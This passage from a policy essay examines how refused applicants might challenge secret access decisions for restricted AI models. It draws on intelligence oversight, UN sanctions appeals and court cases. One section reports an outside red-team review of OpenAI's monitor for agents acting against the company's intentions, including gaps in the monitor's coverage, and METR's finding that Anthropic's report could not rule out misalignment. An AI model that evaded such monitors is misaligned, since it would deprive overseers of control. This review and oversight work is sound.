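Oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland tried to close this gap. Each examined how its own country's intelligence services exchanged data about foreign fighters with services abroad, and they compared their methods. But secrecy laws prevented them from discussing classified details with one another. In a joint statement in November 2018, they warned that oversight could fall behind cooperation between the services and asked for more freedom to share what they found.

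The oversight bodies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have had a review council since 2016, where they compare practices and discuss possible cooperation. The council cannot open a joint investigation or demand a partner's files, so each body still works within its own country's law.

An AI company could face the same restriction. If the National Security Agency gave a developer classified test results, and the developer relied on them to refuse an applicant, a reviewer could see the refusal but would need the agency's consent to see the reason. A club can avoid some of this by agreeing at the start that its cleared reviewer does not count as an outsider. Adding this rule later would be hard, because every partner would have to agree after the secrets had been shared.

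### What METR found at OpenAI and Anthropic

The review of OpenAI covered the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for signs that they are acting against its intentions. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers could read internal code, documents and the monitor's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they worked on OpenAI's devices with an escort.

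The two researchers found several flaws. They estimated that 75% to 94% of agent activity by OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. When they began, the system did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it has since extended monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. It also told the researchers it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but they have not checked this.

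OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a shorter account that left out some details of the flaws. This redaction seems fair, because instructions for avoiding a monitor are dangerous to publish, and readers could still learn how much the monitor covered and that it had serious weaknesses.

METR had much less information for its October review of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of a report the company wrote in August. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed only minor wording and some of its method.

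Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning models pursuing aims their makers do not intend. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could learn this only from a reviewer who had seen both versions.

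On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms, promising a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can still demand redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

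METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers where important evidence was missing.

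Anthropic might redact information because helping a rival catch up could make AI more dangerous, or because keeping the rival behind is good for its business. A reader cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Anthropic would be more credible if someone outside the company decided disputed cases.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day, 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic stated in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just under two times,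 but called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) made a company's influence visible by publishing both its original assessment of an Anthropic report from February and an update that reflected Anthropic's planned changes, with an explanation of the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR had objected to before Anthropic responded, including that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

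### How independent is METR?

METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. Anthropic's terms require that evaluators own no shares in the company they examine.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a sufficient check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks ordinary rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

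METR's limited authority is a more serious concern than any friendships its staff have at the companies. Its criticism shows that staff are willing to contradict the companies despite such friendships. But METR lacks a bank supervisor's protection against being dismissed for finding a problem.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies want auditors to verify their claims before anyone has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor's approval could then make an uncertain judgement look like an established fact.

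This is much less of a problem for access decisions. A reviewer can use existing methods to check whether a company followed its written rules, answered within two weeks or gave two similar applicants the same result. A small team could start now, while researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger of the models.

### Why the UK institute had no right to test Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test it beforehand, although similar US organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

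The institute has plenty of expertise, but it needed the company's permission. It is also unclear how freely Anthropic chose, because the unpublished US framework may restrict what developers share with other governments. If it does, a British inspector would face much the same obstacle as an intelligence reviewer who needs a foreign partner's consent. Attackers may target British hospitals and banks with the help of a model that no British official has been able to test.

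### RUSI's rules for letting evaluators in safely

Companies often cite security when they limit outside access. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, published a paper offering a way to judge these claims, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

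RUSI's framework uses three levels of access.

- With black-box access, an evaluator can put questions to a model and read its answers, but sees only basic documents about how it works.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as how likely the model was to choose other words, and may let the evaluator retrain it on new examples.
- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and the company's own test results.

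Deeper access allows better tests, but also increases the possible damage. Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks.

- Someone steals the model.
- Someone learns enough to reproduce its abilities.
- Someone tampers with it.
- Someone gets round its safeguards.
- An evaluator exposes information by accident.
- An attacker obtains an evaluator's login.
- An evaluator's access continues after the work has finished.

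The framework matches each kind of access with these risks and divides the precautions between the developer and the evaluator. Two of its principles are to give no more access than the task requires and to end that access on a fixed date. The framework is more useful than a general debate about openness and security, because a company that refuses a request would have to name the risk and explain why no precaution would be adequate.

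A reviewer could answer most questions about access decisions from the applicants' files and the names of the staff who decided, and would rarely need the model's weights. The main dangers of giving a reviewer access would be accidental exposure, a stolen login and access that lasted too long, which companies already have to manage for their own employees.

The framework does not cover government inspectors, so it would not have settled the UK institute's case. It also does not define how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap. It commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", but a company and an evaluator could disagree about what is sufficient.

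### The Hall and Hassabis proposals

Two proposals would replace one-off invitations with a permanent institution. The political scientist Andrew Hall made one in *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, after Anthropic launched its first group of Mythos partners. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the other on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was soon considering a similar plan.

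| | Hall | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | An independent version of Project Glasswing for the whole industry | A new US standards body for the most advanced AI |
| Who pays | Funding separate from Anthropic's; no source named | AI companies |
| Main task | Fast, predictable tests of new models | Tests for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, up to 30 days before release |
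| Must companies take part? | No, but cloud providers and large customers could insist on it | Not at first; later, as a condition of releasing a model in the United States |
| What happens to a company that breaks the rules | The Federal Trade Commission could act if it had broken a public promise | It could eventually lose the right to release the model |

Hall, who helped design Meta's Oversight Board for disputes about online content, wants the body he proposes to work without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission can already pursue a company that publicly adopts a code and then violates it. Hall points to an advertising body that has taken more than 120 compliance actions under such an arrangement. But a company can avoid that risk by not adopting a code. Hall also warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel that makes competitors ask for permission, as newspapers once had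 to ask their rivals for admission to the Associated Press.

Hassabis's plan would eventually bind companies that would rather stay out. But Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom are former chief AI officials at US agencies, are concerned about how it would be funded. They compare this arrangement with the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but critics worry that these representatives' own interests can shift. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards.

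Funding would not help without guaranteed access. At present a company usually grants access one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement, and can decline the next request. Nguyen and colleagues want each company to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. Anyone reviewing trusted-access decisions would need a similar guarantee of access to the application files, which neither proposal covers. Both proposals focus on testing models, so a company could pass every test and still unfairly reject applications from its competitors.

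Deciding what to classify is harder for an AI inspection body than for FINRA, because inspecting stockbrokers does not reveal information about new weapons. A body that tested every company's unreleased models would soon hold national secrets and attract spies. Classifying too little of this information could help attackers, but classifying too much might turn the body into a branch of the intelligence services that nobody outside could question.

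Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting three tiers of disclosure before the first dangerous finding: public ratings, findings that only the company sees, and classified details of what a model can do. The public tier would also need to include information about process, such as the number of refused applicants. Otherwise officials could classify that information along with the test results.

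## How can a refusal be challenged when the reasons are secret?

A closed group can give most refused applicants a general reason, and a reviewer with security clearance can check any details it must withhold. Courts and the United Nations have handled secret evidence in similar ways for years, with mixed results. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI offer refused applicants little more than a chance to try again.

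### Four different disputes

| Dispute | What the complainant usually knows | What would put things right |
|---|---|---|
| A club refuses an applicant | Its own circumstances, but often not the reason | A reason, and a second decision by someone else |
| A club expels or suspends a member | How it used its access, but perhaps not what the club thinks it did | Quick restoration of access |
| Members disagree about a breach | Much of the secret material, since both sides received it | A finding about who was responsible |
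| A leak or a late warning harms an outsider | Only the damage | An investigation, and perhaps compensation |

An expelled member usually has a stronger claim than a refused applicant because it may have built its security work around the technology. It can also answer an accusation about its own conduct, but that doesn't help if the club suspended it because of its country, as FIRST appears to have done with Russian teams.

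Outsiders are in the weakest position. If criminals steal a clinic's records through an unpatched flaw, the clinic may never learn that a closed group had known about the flaw for weeks. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly creates no duty to warn anyone. The clinic could try to sue whoever leaked the flaw but would rarely know who that was. An outsider therefore needs an investigation more than an appeal. A cleared reviewer could investigate and publish the findings once users have installed the fix.

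### How the Kadi judgments changed a UN blacklist

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL). Governments must freeze their money, stop them from crossing borders and not sell them arms. A committee of the Council's 15 members decides whom to list, often using secret intelligence.

The UN Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He did not see the evidence and could not complain to an independent body. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. It held that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Security Council decision, and that Kadi had been entitled to know the case against him and have a court review it. The court left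 the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze. He sued again and won again in July 2013. The court held that at least one of the stated reasons must have factual support, and that judges may look at secret evidence themselves to check. The EU had no evidence to show them, because it had relied on the UN committee's summary.

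After the 2008 judgment, European governments could not obey both the Security Council and their own courts. The Council had set up a "focal point" in 2006 to receive requests for removal from its lists. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) count the focal point as a step towards due process, but it only passed requests on to governments. In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list. Kadi applied to the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed his name in October 2012, nine months before his second victory in court.

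### How the Ombudsperson reviews a case

The Ombudsperson can recommend that the committee keep or remove a name. Yassine Chekkouri's request took 14 months (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*).

1. The Ombudsperson sent the request to the committee on 23 June 2023 and spent six months gathering information from governments.
2. A four-month period of dialogue followed. In this phase the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, usually in a face-to-face interview, and then writes a report.
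3. The committee received the report on 23 April 2024, and the Ombudsperson presented it on 21 June.
4. The committee removed Chekkouri's name on 23 August.
5. Chekkouri received formal notice and a redacted copy of the report on 6 September.

At the fourth step, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it. This reverses the supplier groups' consensus rule. A member that opposes removal can have the question referred to the full Security Council, which has another 60 days to decide. According to the United Nations, the committee had not overturned any recommendation by May 2024.

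By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 requests through this process, granting 71 and refusing 31. It removed another name in June 2025. The 70% success rate is not strong evidence that the committee had listed many people wrongly, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today. Someone who helped al-Qaida in 2003 may qualify for removal now.

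The Ombudsperson cannot make a government hand over its intelligence. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven governments did not reply. The office had agreements or arrangements with 22 governments for access to classified information. Malanjum recommends signing these agreements before a case arises, because the deadlines leave little time to negotiate them later. An AI company's cleared reviewer should also have access agreements in place before the first case.

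The Ombudsperson is also not fully independent. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024) reports that the Council extended the mandate for three years and reaffirmed that the office takes no instructions from any government. But the UN Secretariat still controls the office's budget and much of its administration, and a shortage of money has threatened the trips needed to interview petitioners. Biersteker and van den Herik point out that people on the UN's other sanctions lists, who are the majority, have no Ombudsperson.

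### What the US government owed a wind-farm company

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. In September President Obama ordered the company to sell the projects. Neither CFIUS nor the president gave Ralls the evidence behind these orders.

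In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had taken the company's property without due process. Ralls was entitled to notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to answer that evidence. The court did not order the government to reveal anything classified. It also did not review whether the company's wind farms were a threat, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. Ralls settled the case in 2015 and sold the projects.

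The three requirements are modest, and the government could meet them without revealing secrets. Officials would also have to separate the classified material from the rest, which discourages them from treating a whole file as secret because of one paragraph.

*Ralls* would probably not help most organisations that cannot get access to a restricted AI model. The constitutional guarantee of due process binds the government, not private companies, and it protects property that someone already has. A company that has never had access to a model has no property right in it.

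Even a customer that loses access because of a government order may have no right to a hearing. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against nursing home residents who wanted a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. The Commerce Department sent its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, so the customers in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) would probably have been in the same position. De Mooy wants developers to have a right to written reasons and an appeal, but customers would need a separate right.

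### Lawyers who can read the evidence but not discuss it

Parliament introduced special advocates in Britain in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who sees the government's secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. The judge also sees the evidence, but the person and their ordinary lawyers do not.

The special advocate can talk freely with the person before reading the secret evidence. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government can object. The person may still write to the advocate, who can do little more than acknowledge the letter. If the secret evidence places the person at a meeting in Birmingham on 4 May, the advocate cannot ask the person where they were that day. The advocate can still argue that the source is unreliable, or that the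 government has kept something secret without good reason.

In 2009 Britain's highest court softened this rule for people under control orders, which could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day. It held that the government could not rely on secret evidence unless it told these people enough about the allegations to give their special advocate useful instructions. Two years later the court refused to extend this requirement to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was claiming discrimination, because he had less at stake than someone confined to his home.

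A company refused access to an AI model is closer to the immigration officer than to the terrorism suspect. Paying a special advocate for every refusal would be hard to justify, and a neutral reviewer can ask many of the same questions. But a reviewer who works with one host for years may come to trust it too much. A special advocate would be worth the cost when a club wants to expel an important member on secret evidence, because the advocate would have a duty to argue the member's side.

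### The stock exchange that would not explain itself

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas in the 1950s. They depended on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange for prices and quick trading. The exchange approved the lines temporarily, then ordered its members to disconnect them in February 1959 without warning Silver. He repeatedly asked why, but the exchange refused to tell him.

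In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange's duty to police its members did not excuse making them cut their wire connections to outside brokers without giving those brokers reasons or a hearing. The Court thought a hearing would help the exchange avoid mistakes and make it harder for the exchange to act from improper motives.

The Supreme Court made clear in the office-supply case of 1985 that *Silver* depended on the stock exchange's special role under federal law, so the ruling does not give every expelled member a right to a hearing. AI companies have no such role today. If Congress gave them power to police access to dangerous models and protected them from competition claims, *Silver* would be a good reason to expect fair procedures in return.

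### A commission that seems never to have had a case

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing body, the Confidentiality Commission, for disputes about leaks. The treaty's inspectors visit chemical plants, where they may see trade secrets as well as information about weapons. A government that believes the treaty's secretariat or another government has leaked its information can go to the commission if the two sides cannot settle the matter themselves.

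The commission's 20 members include diplomats, technical experts and lawyers. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty (OPCW, 2016). They have two-year terms and can help the two sides reach an agreement or arbitrate.

There is no public sign that the commission has ever handled a real dispute, though its members practise on invented ones at their annual meetings. In 2018 OPCW described them as ready to act "if called upon", and in its *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) it was still preparing them for disputes "that may arise". The treaty's member states have nevertheless kept the commission's rules up to date, most recently in November 2022.

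The lack of cases might mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, that governments settle disputes privately, or that they never find out about leaks. A chemical company cannot bring a case itself and would have to persuade its government to act. The OPCW is also not liable under the treaty for leaks by its staff, so a company that proved a leak might get no compensation from it.

Even an unused commission has some value for a club. If two members of an AI programme accused each other of leaking an attack method, they would not have to spend the first month arguing about who should judge. A host could easily keep a short list of agreed arbitrators. Secrecy would cause fewer problems than in a refused applicant's challenge, because both members would already have seen much of the sensitive material. Neither the host nor a competitor of either member should choose the arbitrator, and the host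 should be subject to the same procedure because it may have caused the leak.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The table shows the terms that the two companies' published access rules offered in early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a refusal | None promised | Support staff cannot give details of the checks |
| Second attempt | After seven days | If the verification system offers one, or if OpenAI tells the user to reapply |
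| Reasons for removal | None promised | Some notices name the requirement that the user no longer meets |
| Appeal to someone else | None described | None described; support staff cannot override a decision |

Anthropic advises applicants to reapply if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. That works for a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but one that does not know why it was refused can only guess what evidence to send. Applicants can at least download a copy of what they submitted, and anyone who qualifies for a lower tier gets it while Anthropic considers the higher one.

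Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* provides an appeal form for people who think the company has wrongly suspended or closed their account, and the company's safeguards team can investigate. A person banned from Claude therefore has a clearer way to object than a hospital refused access to Mythos.

OpenAI has become slightly more flexible. In a thread on its user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a reply that appears to come from its support staff said that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The current rules now allow another attempt in some cases.

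OpenAI has also admitted removing access from some individual Daybreak Blue users through its own technical error. It apologised and asked them to apply again under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user described losing access without warning after more than a month of approval. Support staff blamed a technical fault. The user reapplied as instructed, but the system found them ineligible, and support staff could not restore the old approval or change the new result.

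This is only the user's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the second decision. But a company that removes someone's access by mistake should normally restore it first and then ask for new evidence. The procedure didn't need to be secret in that case, and a human reviewer with authority to correct mistakes might have resolved it in an afternoon.

### A hospital-software firm refused on secret intelligence

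Suppose a firm makes software that 60 hospitals use to manage medicines. It applies for access to a restricted AI model to search its own code for flaws. An intelligence agency tells the host not to admit the firm because of a concern about one of its suppliers, but does not name the supplier. The agency believes a foreign government controls this supplier, and does not want to reveal that anyone is watching.

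The table follows the firm through one possible procedure.

| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 March | The host refuses the application, gives the ground as "risk of access by a third party", states that some reasons are secret and explains how to object |
| Summary of reasons | 8 March | With the agency's agreement, the host tells the firm that the concern is about outside companies that can change its code |
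| The firm's answer | 22 March | The firm lists nine such suppliers and shows that it ended its contract with one of them in November |
| Internal review | 1 April | An employee who took no part in the first decision and does no sales work reconsiders it, but upholds the refusal because the host has not seen the full intelligence |
| Request for outside review | 8 April | The firm asks for a cleared reviewer |
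| Cleared reviewer | 8 May | The reviewer reads the intelligence and finds that it dates from October and concerns the supplier that the firm dropped in November |
| Final decision | 15 May | The host admits the firm, or gives the reviewer written reasons for refusing |

The procedure takes 75 days at most, compared with 14 months for Chekkouri. If the host misses a deadline, the case should move to the next step automatically. Automatic approval would be too dangerous, because a backlog could then give a hostile applicant access.

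Without the one-line summary, the firm might have sent useless evidence about its own employees. Because the firm has nine suppliers, the summary does not reveal which one the agency suspects. If the firm had only one supplier, the summary would reveal the secret, so the host would have to skip the summary and send the case straight to the cleared reviewer.

The reviewer can also ask questions that the firm's lawyer would not know to ask. For example, they could ask for the dates of all nine contracts, and so learn the date they need without revealing which contract matters. A special advocate who had read the intelligence would need permission to ask the same question.

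If the agency were right and the supplier still worked for the firm, the reviewer would uphold the refusal and could tell the firm only that the evidence was sufficient. The reviewer could also press the agency to warn the firm privately, because 60 hospitals would be running software that a foreign government might be able to change, and their safety matters more than the firm's application.

The problem is harder if the agency will not let the reviewer see its intelligence. The host could refuse the firm for a limited time, such as 90 days, and then decide again without the secret warning unless the agency had agreed to show the reviewer the evidence. Hosts would dislike this rule because the warning might be true. Without a time limit, however, a mistake or an official's grudge could shut a company out for good, and nobody outside the agency could check the reason.

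### Would appeals be too slow or too revealing?

An appeal need not delay protective measures. The refusal stays in force while the reviewer considers the appeal, and a host that suspects misuse can suspend a member immediately and hear its side afterwards. A suspended member should get a notice within a day or two, and the reviewer should take its case before those of new applicants because the member may be dealing with an attack.

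Delay mainly hurts the applicant, because a 75-day appeal could use up much of the head start that makes early access valuable. Defenders could keep using a lower tier during the appeal. The host can also settle most disputes at the first or second step, since correcting a missing document or a mistaken identity does not require a reviewer with a security clearance.

There may be fewer appeals than companies fear. The Ombudsperson accepted only 111 requests between the office's creation and September 2024. But Malanjum thinks this may be partly because many people on the list do not know the procedure exists, so the low number does not show that everyone else is content. A host should explain the right to object in every refusal.

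The more serious worry is that a hostile group could send in several applications that differ in one detail, compare the reasons for refusal and learn what to hide. But it can already learn something from a plain yes or no, and Anthropic's seven-day rule would allow about 50 attempts a year. Allowing one appeal per refusal, only for applicants whose identity the host has confirmed, would add little to what the group can learn. The host can also give a reason in general terms, such as weak account security, without revealing how it detected the problem.

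Secret evidence about a particular person or supplier needs more protection than the entry criteria, and sometimes the host will be unable to give even a summary of it. Hosts may be tempted to claim this too often, so the cleared reviewer should check each claim. The UN now sends a redacted report even to people who stay on its al-Qaida list, so an AI company would need a very good reason to tell a hospital supplier less.
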